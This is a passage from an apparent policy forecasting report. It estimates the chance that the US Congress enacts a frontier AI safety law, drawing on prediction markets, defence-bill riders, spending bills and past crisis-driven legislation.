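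To correct for this, the next table splits the next Congress into two cases, one in which Democratic leaders make a frontier statute a priority (an estimated 40% chance) and one in which they don't. The inputs in the two cases average out to the central column above.

| Stage | Leaders make it a priority (40%) | They don't (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee approval | 90% | 40% | 60% |
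| Floor time | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 60 Senate votes | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Agreement between the chambers | 80% | 55% | 65% |
| Signature or veto override | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| **All five** | **25%** | **1%** | **11%** |

The same average inputs now give 11% instead of 5%. Nearly all of that comes from the first case.

The President's row is the same in both cases because leaders' enthusiasm for the bill could raise or lower his odds. Leaders who badly want a law will make concessions to get his signature. But Trump has promised to veto the Democrats' agenda, and a bill at the top of it is an obvious target. If their enthusiasm lowered his odds from 55% to 45%, the total would fall from 11% to about 9%.

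Multiplication also misses bills that pass inside another bill. Under these inputs, committees approve a statute but leaders never give it floor time in about 18% of outcomes. If the full statute becomes law as part of the defence bill or a funding package in a tenth of those cases, the total rises by nearly two percentage points, to about 12%.

This is close to the record of major regulatory bills, which passed in 14% of attempts under divided government and 21% overall. The agreement is only weak support because that record influenced the inputs. The 25% in the first column is also close to the odds that Curry and Lee's figures gave for a leadership priority after the discount for weak laws.

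### Stronger laws have worse odds

The 11% estimate covers laws of very different strength. The next table separates them, assuming in each case that Democratic leaders have made that kind of law a priority.

| Stage | Disclosure and audits, overriding some state laws | Stronger federal powers, leaving stricter state laws in place | Licensing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee approval | 90% | 90% | 60% |
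| Floor time | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 60 Senate votes | 80% | 55% | 10% |
| Agreement between the chambers | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Signature or veto override | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| **Chance if leaders back it** | **31%** | **8%** | **0.2%** |
| Chance that leaders back it | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| **Contribution to the total** | **9 points** | **1 point** | **About 0** |

A bill built on disclosure and audits accounts for about nine-tenths of the estimate. Nuala O'Connor, a former Walmart technology lawyer, described a similar bill to Newsweek. She saw support in both parties for safety requirements, and thought these might be independent testing and published reports on safety frameworks and incidents.

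CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, but licensing has since lost support. Nearly every Republican and probably some Democrats would now oppose a bill like MONITOR. Its odds are so poor that the 0.2% estimate mostly reflects possible errors in the other inputs.

Traders on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, ranked the options similarly. In *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, they gave limits on deepfakes a 43% chance of enactment by 3 January 2027, compared with 23% for more liability for AI harms and 13% for restrictions on models above a certain size or amount of computing power. There was little trading, so the order is more useful than the percentages.

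### What markets and forecasters expected

Most public forecasts on federal AI law concern 2026, and none uses the four-part test. Polymarket's price for an AI safety bill was 30% on 18 May, according to Orrery (2026), and had dropped to 9% by 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*, a page that copies market prices and rules. On 3 June, ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* listed a similar contract on Kalshi, another exchange, at 17%.

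The average forecast of 820 users on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* was 21% in about late June. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* reprints the terms of that question. Manifold also ran its own market on the most capable models, *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026).

Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) put the chance of mandatory safety checks by January 2029 at 35% in August 2025. That figure had fallen to 25% by about November, according to Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025). Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025) is the closest match to licensing.

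| Forecast | Date | Chance | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 3 June 2026 | 9% | A bill signed by 31 December 2026 that forbids making or releasing specific AI systems, limits how companies train them, bars some uses, or requires human oversight |
| Kalshi | 3 June 2026 | 17% | A bill that becomes law by 1 January 2027 and forbids products built on large language models, limits their training, bars some uses, or specifically restricts their trade with other countries |
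| Metaculus | About late June 2026 | 21% | A law or executive order in 2026 that puts a new safety requirement on private AI companies because of a model's general capability |
| Manifold | June 2026 | 35% | A law or final agency rule between 16 June and 31 December 2026 that sets mandatory requirements, vetting or licensing for models like Claude Mythos 5 |
| Metaculus | About November 2025 | 25% | A law, regulation or executive order before 20 January 2029 that mandates safety checks for AI models |
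| Metaculus | Opened June 2025 | 10% | Formal government veto power over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028 |

Differences in the questions' terms explain much of the spread. A law that required only audits, published frameworks and incident reports would pass the four-part test but contain none of Polymarket's four provisions. A narrow ban on one use of chatbots would fail the test but contain at least one of those provisions. In Manifold's market on the most capable models, a trader who bet against the 35% price estimated a 15–18% chance of a yes but only about a 3% chance of a statute, with agency rules accounting for most of the difference.

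The Metaculus question on safety checks has the most useful deadline, 17 days after the 120th Congress ends. Its 25% forecast includes executive orders and regulations, which a President can issue without Congress. If statutes made up half of that probability, the odds of a statute would be about 12%. But the forecast predates the mid-2026 incidents and the midterms, which probably both raised the odds of a law.

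These crowds have been badly wrong when they were small. On Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, 25 forecasters once put the chance of a law before 2026 at 65%, and the forecast later fell to 1%. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* covered binding AI requirements by the same date. Its crowd finished at 1%, and no such law passed. The Take It Down Act did not count because it regulates the publication of images, not AI systems.

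Experts have been more willing to predict government action than legislation. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. The June export controls didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. Such a restriction wouldn't require an act of Congress, so the forecast is a poor guide to whether one will pass.

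### Do crises speed up laws?

Political scientists use "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of the public and officials at the same time. Thomas Birkland, who gave the term its standard definition in *After Disaster* (1997), found that such events change policy more when an organised group already has a solution to promote. Post-crisis laws fit this pattern fairly well.

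| Event | Federal response | Time to enactment |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers (September 2008) | Bank rescue | 18 days |
| School shooting in Uvalde, Texas (May 2022) | Gun safety law | 32 days |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act, on surveillance | 45 days |
| Enron's bankruptcy (December 2001) | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, on company accounts | 8 months |
| Ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline (May 2021) | Duty to report cyber incidents, inside a spending law | 10 months |
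| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill (March 1989) | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| School shooting at Sandy Hook (December 2012) | No gun law | – |
| *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill (April 2010) | No drilling safety law | – |

The two fastest responses to national emergencies gave the government money or powers. Laws that put new duties on an industry took 8 to 17 months, and factors besides the original event helped two of them pass. Congress had argued over oil spill liability for more than a decade before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, so it already had much of the text. Sarbanes-Oxley was moving slowly until the telecoms company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud in June 2002, and President Bush signed the law five weeks later.

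The list is short and omits many forgotten disasters, which probably produced fewer laws. It is also little help in weighing a disaster that hasn't happened. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16% by 2031, or very roughly 6% during the next Congress.

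After such a disaster, 40% seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that Congress passes a comprehensive statute before January 2029. The estimate isn't higher because a disaster in 2028 might leave too little time. The possibility of a disaster therefore adds 0.06 × (40 − 12), or about 1.7 points, which brings the estimate for the next Congress to **about 14%**. A disaster is also the only realistic route to licensing. If one in ten such disasters led to a licensing law, the odds of that law would be about 0.6%.

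The 14% estimate depends most on the leaders' priorities. If their chance of adopting a frontier statute were 20% instead of 40%, the estimate would be about 10%, and at 60% it would be about 18%. Allowing for errors in the other inputs too, anything from 5% to 30% is defensible.

### Why the incidents of mid-2026 produced no law

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks of each other, as LawAI noted. The best known was the July breach of Hugging Face. By early December Congress had passed nothing in response.

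One reason is that nobody died and the victims were companies. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concluded that the Hugging Face breach would probably not have triggered a report under the European Union's definition of a serious incident for AI systems, partly because it caused no physical damage. It would be odd for members of Congress to treat an event as a disaster when an existing AI law might not count it as a serious incident. The public also learned about the failures from the organisations responsible, after the danger had passed, whereas an oil spill or a bank failure is visible while it is happening.

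Leaders' priorities were another obstacle. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in an older forecast that Congress "can turn on a dime" if its leaders want it to. Its example was spring 2020, when pandemic relief pushed aside work on the defence bill and later changed its contents. In September 2026, however, the Speaker didn't want to act.

The lack of a law by December is only weak evidence against one in 2027. By then, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face breach, and the House had spent six weeks of that in recess. Sarbanes-Oxley and the cyber reporting law both took longer to pass. Enron alone might not have been enough to get Sarbanes-Oxley through Congress, and the AI incidents of 2026 could likewise turn out to be the first of two shocks.

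### Signs that should move the estimate

The next table shows how far each event on its own should move the 14% estimate. The new figures come from changing the matching input above, so they are judgements too.

| Sign | When to look | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic leaders give a frontier statute one of the reserved low bill numbers | January to March 2027 | 27% |
| Leaders choose other priorities, and no committee schedules a markup | End of 2027 | 6% |
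| Two or more Republican senators besides Hawley sponsor a bill that trades federal duties for an override of state laws | Any time | 17% |
| Trump says he will sign a particular comprehensive bill | Any time | 22% |
| Trump threatens to veto the leading bill | Any time | 6% |
| The Senate passes a comprehensive bill | Any time | 44% |
| AI causes a disaster that kills dozens of people | Before mid-2028 | 40% |

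House passage alone would be much weaker evidence than Senate passage, because Democrats can pass almost any bill in the House without Republican votes. The number of AI bills introduced in January is weaker evidence still. A hearing or a new select committee would show interest, but Congress had plenty of interest and meetings in 2023 and 2024 and did not pass a comprehensive law.

The White House accord provides an earlier test. If the six companies have not named their auditors by 31 December, or miss the January deadline for minimum standards, Republicans would find it harder to cite the accord as a reason to wait, which would raise the odds by a point or two. Prompt compliance could raise or lower the odds, since it would weaken the case for a law but also make one easier for the companies to accept.

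A lack of visible progress in mid-2028 should lower the estimate only somewhat, because so many laws pass in a Congress's last months. But a bill with neither committee approval nor a negotiated text by the November 2028 election has almost no chance.

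## Attach provisions to the annual defence bill

A bill that leaders never schedule, or that one senator blocks, can still become law as part of another bill. The hitchhiker study found that about half of all successful bills become law this way. The NDAA is the most dependable bill for carrying provisions connected to national security.

### Why Congress passes it every year

Congress has enacted a defence authorisation act every year since 1961. The act sets policy for the Pentagon and authorises spending, but separate appropriations bills supply the money, so the Pentagon would stay open if the act did not pass. New military construction projects could not start, though, and the legal authority for many enlistment and retention bonuses would run out on 31 December. Few members want to explain those consequences to people at a military base in their district. Many also have their own provisions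 in the bill, which gives them another reason to vote for it.

The annual defence act usually becomes law after the fiscal year has begun. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) puts the average enactment date since fiscal 1977 at 45 days into the fiscal year, or mid-November, and recent acts have passed in December. Presidents vetoed the bill for six of those fiscal years, but Congress still enacted one each time, usually after changing the text to satisfy the President.

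The bill for fiscal 2027 has been harder to pass than most. On 30 June 2026 the House rejected the terms of debate for its version, 198 to 224. On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version when a vote to end debate got 50 of the 60 votes it needed. The House passed its bill on 22 July, 216 to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that nearly all Democrats voted no because of Trump's war in Iran. House leaders had also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a voter ID bill that had stalled in the Senate. Even so, negotiators had a compromise text by 8 December, and none of its nine divisions is named after the voting bill.

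### How a provision gets in

A provision is easiest to add through the committee's own draft, because opponents then need the votes to remove it. In 2026 the House Armed Services Committee put a framework for deploying AI models quickly into its draft, and the provision was still in the bill when the committee finished. Members can also offer amendments at the markup, which lasted 14 hours in 2026 and ended in a 44–12 vote, according to MeriTalk. The committee adopts minor amendments in bundles, one of which ordered a report on a planned defence AI institute in 2026. The Senate committee does most of this work in private.

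On the House floor, the Rules Committee chooses which amendments members may offer, and in July it allowed 320.

The Senate relies on a managers' package, a set of amendments that nobody seems to oppose. The committee's chair and senior minority member assemble it and ask for unanimous consent to adopt it, so one senator can stop the whole package. Marco Rubio, then a Florida senator, did so in 2021 because it left out his bill on goods made with forced labour in China. Congress passed that bill separately a few weeks later.

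The chairs and senior minority members of the two armed services committees make the most important decisions in private talks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to these four, Roger Wicker and Jack Reed in the Senate and Mike Rogers and Adam Smith in the House. They don't need a Senate-passed bill to work from. The Senate never passed its own version for fiscal 2022, 2023 or 2025, and negotiators used the Senate committee's text instead.

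They then put the agreed text into a bill already partway through Congress. The House Rules Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), for example, used S. 1071, which began as a bill to remove one man's remains from a military cemetery in Texas. Both chambers vote on the result with almost no chance to amend it. The negotiators can therefore get a provision into law that appeared in neither chamber's bill, or drop one that a chamber passed easily.

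When a provision falls outside the armed services committees' subject, negotiators normally ask the chairs and senior minority members of the responsible committees in both chambers to clear it. An objection from one chair is usually enough to keep it out. Export controls, for example, belong to the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. A provision can also fail because it is tied to an unrelated measure. In 2025 House aides told Fox News that a ban on a central bank digital currency had been tied to a housing package, and that keeping both would have required giving up too much.

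### Fiscal 2021: two large riders and a veto

The defence act for fiscal 2021 included the National AI Initiative Act, which the chair and the senior Republican of the House Science Committee had written. It set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research and authorised more than $6 billion over five years. It also required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which the agency published in January 2023.

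The Corporate Transparency Act, also in the fiscal 2021 defence act, is the better precedent for a safety law. It required tens of millions of companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them, with fines of up to $500 a day and up to two years in prison for wilful violations. It would have met the first three conditions of the four-part test. Versions had been before Congress since 2008, and the House passed one by 249 to 173 in 2019. It got into the defence bill because the Treasury supported it, it had an obvious link to terrorist finance, and the Senate Banking Committee's leaders from both parties were already negotiating a wider law on money laundering.

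President Trump vetoed the defence bill on 23 December 2020. He objected that it did not repeal Section 230 and that it would rename bases that honoured Confederates. The riders on AI and company ownership were not the reason for the veto, but they would have failed with the rest of the bill if the veto had stood.

| Vote | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| First passage, December 2020 | 335–78 | 84–13 |
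| Override, 28 December 2020 and 1 January 2021 | 322–87 | 81–13 |

In the House, 109 Republicans voted to override, more than three times as many as an override would need in the next House. The thirteen senators who voted no included Cruz, Hawley, Kennedy and Paul, all prominent in the 2026 AI debate.

If Trump vetoed a defence bill containing a safety provision, Republicans voting to override him would be defying him over military pay and construction as well as AI, whereas with a standalone safety statute they would be defying him over AI alone. He therefore has a stronger reason to get a provision removed before the defence bill reaches him.

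Provisions attached to the defence bill can still go unenforced or unfunded after they become law. The fiscal 2021 act included the Corporate Transparency Act, but in March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies and limited the reporting duty to foreign ones. The fiscal 2021 act also authorised subsidies for chip factories, but Congress didn't supply the money until August 2022.

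### Fiscal 2026: investment limits in, GAIN AI out

Congress needed more than one attempt to pass limits on American investment in Chinese technology. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add a version to its defence bill. The sponsors had already weakened the proposal, replacing a government review that could block investments with a requirement to notify the government. Negotiators still dropped the amendment because Patrick McHenry, the Republican chair of the House Financial Services Committee, opposed it and preferred sanctions on particular Chinese companies.

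The Association of American Universities' *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note* records that the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act became law as part of the defence act for fiscal 2026. McHenry had left Congress by then, and the Treasury already had rules on such investments under a 2023 executive order, so a law imposed fewer new requirements on investors than it would have earlier. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* reports that the defence act also required the Treasury to extend its rules to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

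The Senate's version of the defence bill, passed 77 to 20 in October 2025, included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. The House version did not. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) lists Microsoft and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the act's supporters, and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association among its opponents. The White House also opposed it, and negotiators followed the House version and dropped the act. They also left out the preemption of state AI laws that Republican leaders wanted.

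The AI provisions that passed mostly gave work to defence and intelligence agencies. According to Lawfare, the act set up a committee of senior defence officials to forecast AI progress and plan for artificial general intelligence, and required the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage. The Pentagon must also tell Congress when it waives its safeguards for autonomous weapons. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026) counted nearly three times as many AI measures in the act as in the previous year's.

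That previous act, for fiscal 2025, created the legal basis for the AI Security Center. But a broader AI package that Speaker Johnson and Senate leader Schumer were working on for the end of 2024 didn't materialise (Axios, 2024).

### Fiscal 2027: what each text contains

The next table lists the main AI provisions in the House and Senate bills. Field (2026) compared the two bills in July in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, and the details of the Senate's chip measures come from reports that month.

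| Subject | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI failures | A department-wide programme to report, analyse and fix AI incidents | A strategy for adversarial AI |
| Model testing | None listed | Standards for evaluating biological threats from AI models |
| AI agents | None listed | Security standards, and systems for using agents at scale |
| Use of models | Power to ban certain AI platforms from defence systems; a framework for rapid deployment | Human oversight and responsible development; a check on where outputs come from |
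| Weapons | A review of policy on autonomous weapons and AI targeting | None listed separately |
| Buying AI | None listed | Competition between suppliers and exclusive government rights over its data |
| CAISI | None listed | None listed |
| Chip exports | None listed | The AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts |

The provisions closest to frontier safety are the House's incident programme and the Senate's standards for agents and biological threats. They cover the Pentagon's own use of AI, so they would bind developers only through Pentagon contracts. They could still affect the whole market, because companies may not want to test one version of a model for the Pentagon and another for everyone else. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asked for stronger limits in the final bill, but only on military use.

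CAISI is absent because it belongs to the Commerce Department. A provision on it would need clearance from the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee, which a provision on the Pentagon's testing does not need.

Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Without one, companies that agreed with each other to slow down or to withhold a model could face lawsuits for restricting competition. The exemption would be hard to attach because it would also need the judiciary committees' consent.

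The compromise text, the House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Four of its nine divisions cover the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests, so a rider doesn't need to concern weapons if the right committees want it included. In the bill's research title, AI is named in only one section, a pilot of software that finds sensitive data in AI systems and checks how well it is protected. The same title orders a study of the Pentagon's semiconductor needs.

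Field described eleven technology proposals in the committees' research titles, on subjects such as test sites, drones and biotechnology. At least seven reappear in the compromise under similar headings. A House order for a policy on developing and buying quantum computers seems to have become an "assessment framework". The military AI sections will probably fare similarly, with most becoming law in some form, though a few may be reduced to reports.

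### Why the chip bills did better than GAIN AI

The three chip measures entered the Senate's bill in mid-July. *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (WBIW, 2026) reported the addition of the first, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) named the other two.

- The AI Overwatch Act, by the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
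- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to match American controls on chipmaking equipment.
- The Chip Security Act would require ways to check where exported chips end up.

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites a Politico report. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defence bill, and that Scott's was the last approval they needed.

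GAIN AI also had Senate support but never got that far. The House had not adopted it in 2025, whereas leaders of both chambers backed the 2026 measures. The Overwatch ban does not cover the older H200 chips, which the administration lets Nvidia sell to China case by case, so the President gives up less by accepting it. The ban would also expire unless Congress renewed it. A frontier safety rider could copy both features by starting from what companies already do under the White House accord and expiring after a few years.

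### A survival rate for AI provisions

The next table counts ten attempts to put AI-related provisions into the defence acts for fiscal 2021 and 2024 to 2026. Each had reached one chamber's bill or the final text, or had party leaders working on it. The investment limits count twice because they failed once and then passed. The third column adds the three chip bills as successes, assuming the leaders' agreement holds and the act becomes law.

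| What the provision does | Enacted | With the chip bills | Chance in one future defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives work to the Pentagon or intelligence agencies | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 80% |
| Gives work to civilian agencies | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 40% |
| Restricts companies' dealings with China | 1 of 3 | 4 of 6 | 45% |
| Overrides state AI laws | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 10% |
| Puts safety duties on AI developers | No attempt | No attempt | 15% |
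| **All** | **6 of 10** | **9 of 13** | – |

The figures in the last column are judgements about a provision with similar backing. The average of 60% to 69% is misleading for frontier safety because the defence agencies' provisions account for much of it. The 15% for duties on developers rests mainly on a single case from outside AI, the Corporate Transparency Act.

The counts have a serious weakness because they include only provisions important enough for someone to write about, while the armed services negotiators drop many small ones without public argument. For example, AIP, which follows science policy, noted that the fiscal 2026 act left out a House order for a study of small nuclear reactors at military bases. The counts also treat a weakened provision as a success. Correcting either problem would lower the rates. All ten outcomes come from years when Republicans ran at least one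 chamber, but Democrats will run both from January.

That change helps a CAISI provision more than most. The chair of the Senate Commerce Committee could block the rider, and the likely chair, Maria Cantwell, is a sponsor of the CAISI bill. The advantage is limited, because she also chaired the committee in 2024, when the earlier version failed. Cruz will probably be the committee's senior Republican again, and negotiators would ask for his consent too.

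The next Congress will write two defence bills, for fiscal 2028 and 2029. A provision with a 40% chance of getting into each would probably have about a 50% chance of getting into at least one. The chance would be 64% (1 − 0.6²) if the outcomes were independent, but they aren't, since the same people could object both times.

### What the defence bill can't easily carry

Provisions connected to defence are easier to attach at every step, and rules on theft of model weights, AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons have that connection. A duty on companies to publish safety frameworks has a weaker one, and negotiators would have to take up the dispute over state laws as well as their own disputes. A full frontier statute would also need clearance from each committee with jurisdiction over the subject, so using the defence bill would save floor time but still require the committees to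 agree. If committees have already approved a statute, a 5% chance for each bill seems fair. Over two bills that is just under 10%, which is close to the one-in-ten chance used in the estimate for the next Congress.

Negotiators often settle a disagreement by narrowing a provision. The fiscal 2027 compromise has five pilot programmes in its research title alone. A requirement that companies let the government test every frontier model before release could become a pilot in which the Pentagon tests models it plans to buy, or a report on whether such tests would work. Sponsors might accept that, since a pilot trains staff and produces test methods that a later law could use. One defence act gave the AI Security Center its legal basis, and the next assigned it to protect frontier models.

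A provision also needs to be ready early. In 2026 the House committee's leaders released their draft on 26 May and finished the markup on 4 June, and the Senate committee finished six days later. Text proposed after June has to be added on the floor or in the private talks, where more people can object. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes one candidate for 2027, an October bill that would have the defence secretary set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Because its subject is clearly military, the armed services committees could include it in their own draft without waiting for another committee's chair.

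## Use spending bills and budget reconciliation

The defence bill suits provisions about the military. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which Congress funds through a separate annual bill for Commerce, Justice and science. That bill is one of twelve that Congress writes each year, and sponsors of an AI measure can use them in three ways:

- They can get an agency more money, with instructions on how to spend it.
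- They can forbid an agency to spend money on a particular activity.
- They can persuade leaders to add a whole unrelated law to a funding package.

### Money and instructions for CAISI

CAISI's budget has hardly changed since its creation. For fiscal 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, and a year-long stopgap mostly kept agencies at that year's levels through fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, the statement accompanying the spending act set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI. The statement set no minimum for CAISI, so the administration could have spent less than $10 million on it. Such statements aren't law, but agencies usually follow them because the same committees write the next year's budget.

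The President has asked for a larger increase than Congress has yet approved. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that his fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the new total at $27 million because it counts about $1 million of the increase as adjustments to existing work. About $11 million of the new money would pay for evaluating American and foreign models for weaknesses and national security threats, and another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of frontier models.

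The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House committee's bill would give them slightly less. Expanding CAISI would therefore require taking money from other NIST research, whose supporters also lobby the spending committees. Even at $28 million, CAISI's budget would be less than 3% of what a company must spend on AI development to count as a large developer under the July FRONTIER Act.

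A law making CAISI permanent would authorise money for it but wouldn't settle its budget. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law at $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is $8 million less than the President wanted for the first year. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. The committee adopted another amendment directing CAISI to assess trends in autonomous AI research, but CAISI would have to do that work with whatever the spending committees gave it.

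Support for more CAISI funding is broad. ARI (2026) and 25 other signatories, including safety groups, universities and a software industry association, wrote to House appropriators in April asking for an increase. A 65% chance that CAISI gets at least $20 million in one of fiscal years 2027 to 2029 seems fair. The money would pay for better tests of models that companies choose to share, but it wouldn't require any company to share one.

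Appropriators can also demand information. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes a requirement that agencies report any programme that runs more than 10% over its expected cost. A similar instruction could require CAISI to tell Congress how many frontier models it tested before release and which companies refused testing. This would be easy to write and hard to oppose, and it would give sponsors of a stronger law evidence they don't have now.

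### Forbidding an agency to spend

A limitation rider usually begins "none of the funds made available by this Act may be used to" and then names an activity. DaylightGov's *2026 Funding Bill for Commerce, Justice, and Science Agencies* lists several from one Senate bill, including limits on NASA's work with China and on federal interference with state medical marijuana programmes.

Riders that limit spending fit the rules of both chambers better than other policy provisions do. House Rule XXI and Senate Rule XVI forbid most changes to existing law in annual spending bills, so that policy disputes don't hold up funding. A spending limit usually complies because it only restricts how the money can be used, according to *Examples of Legislative Provisions in Annual Appropriations Acts* (Keith, 2009), a Congressional Research Service report.

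A limitation rider leaves the underlying law in place. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the marijuana rider stopped the Justice Department from prosecuting people who complied with their state's medical marijuana laws. But the judges warned that marijuana was still illegal, and that if Congress restored the money, the department could prosecute the same people for what they did in the meantime. Most riders cover only one year's money, so Congress has to keep renewing them. A stopgap spending bill normally extends the old riders along with the old budgets.

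In *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* (2010), political scientist Jason MacDonald found that Congress uses hundreds of these limits a year and relies on them more when it disagrees with the President about policy, which describes 2027–28 well. The count probably overstates how much riders constrain agencies, since some forbid things that an agency had no plans to do.

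Democrats could use a spending-bill rider to stop the Justice Department from suing states over their AI laws, which Trump's December 2025 order told it to do. They could also bar agencies from buying models that no outside auditor has checked. That would give companies that want federal contracts a reason to hire an auditor, but other companies could ignore the rule.

Opponents of regulation can also use spending bills against a safety law after it passes. Starting in December 2015, Congress repeatedly used them to bar the Securities and Exchange Commission from finishing a rule on companies' disclosure of political spending. If a frontier AI law left its details to the Commerce Department, one sentence in a later spending bill could stop the department from writing them.

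### How whole laws get into funding packages

A new duty on companies changes existing law, so the rules against policy in spending bills should exclude it. In practice they rarely stop party leaders. Keith gives three reasons:

- The rules take effect only if a member objects and the chair agrees.
- The House can waive its rule when it sets the terms of debate, and the Senate can do so by unanimous consent.
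- The rules have gaps. The House doesn't treat stopgaps as general spending bills, and the Senate's ban doesn't cover policy that its own committee writes into a bill with a Senate number.

These rules therefore do much more to stop a single member's floor amendment than to stop a deal between leaders. Leaders still try to keep other provisions out of stopgaps, because they usually write them days before a shutdown would begin. Congress more often attaches whole laws to an omnibus, which combines several of the annual bills, or to a supplemental bill, which adds money during the year.

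The Democratic Congress of 2007–08 used supplemental bills this way. It added a minimum wage increase to a 2007 bill funding the Iraq war, and new education benefits for veterans to a 2008 war funding bill. President Bush had threatened to veto the education benefits because of their cost, but he signed both bills. Democrats could try the same with AI if Trump needs money for something he cares about as much as Bush cared about the war.

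### The cyber incident reporting law

The closest precedent for an AI incident reporting rider is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which became law as part of a funding package in March 2022. It requires hospitals, power companies, banks and other operators of essential services to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

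| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2012 | A wider cybersecurity bill twice falls short of 60 Senate votes |
| May 2021 | A ransomware attack closes the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the East Coast |
| December 2021 | Negotiators leave incident reporting out of the defence bill after a late dispute over who must report ransom payments |
| 1 March 2022 | The Senate passes a reporting bill by unanimous consent, five days after Russia invades Ukraine |
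| 15 March 2022 | President Biden signs the funding package that contains the law |
| April 2024 | CISA publishes a proposed rule |
| October 2025 | CISA misses the legal deadline for the final rule |
| 1 October 2026 | The final rule goes to the White House for review |

The pipeline attack started serious negotiations, and the invasion probably brought them to a conclusion. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law's urgency to fears of Russian cyberattacks. By the time of the invasion, two Senate committee leaders, the Democrat Gary Peters and the Republican Rob Portman, had agreed on a text. Congressional leaders attached it to the package over the Justice Department's objection that reports would go to CISA and not directly to the FBI.

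Sponsors made the reporting duty easier for companies to accept. Regulators can't punish a company based on its own report, and reports are exempt from freedom of information requests. If a company stays silent, CISA can issue a subpoena and then ask the Attorney General to go to court, but the law sets no daily fines. The July FRONTIER Act uses the same 72-hour limit and the same test of reasonable belief, but with fines of up to $1 million a day. An AI rider with the gentler enforcement would have a better chance of passing.

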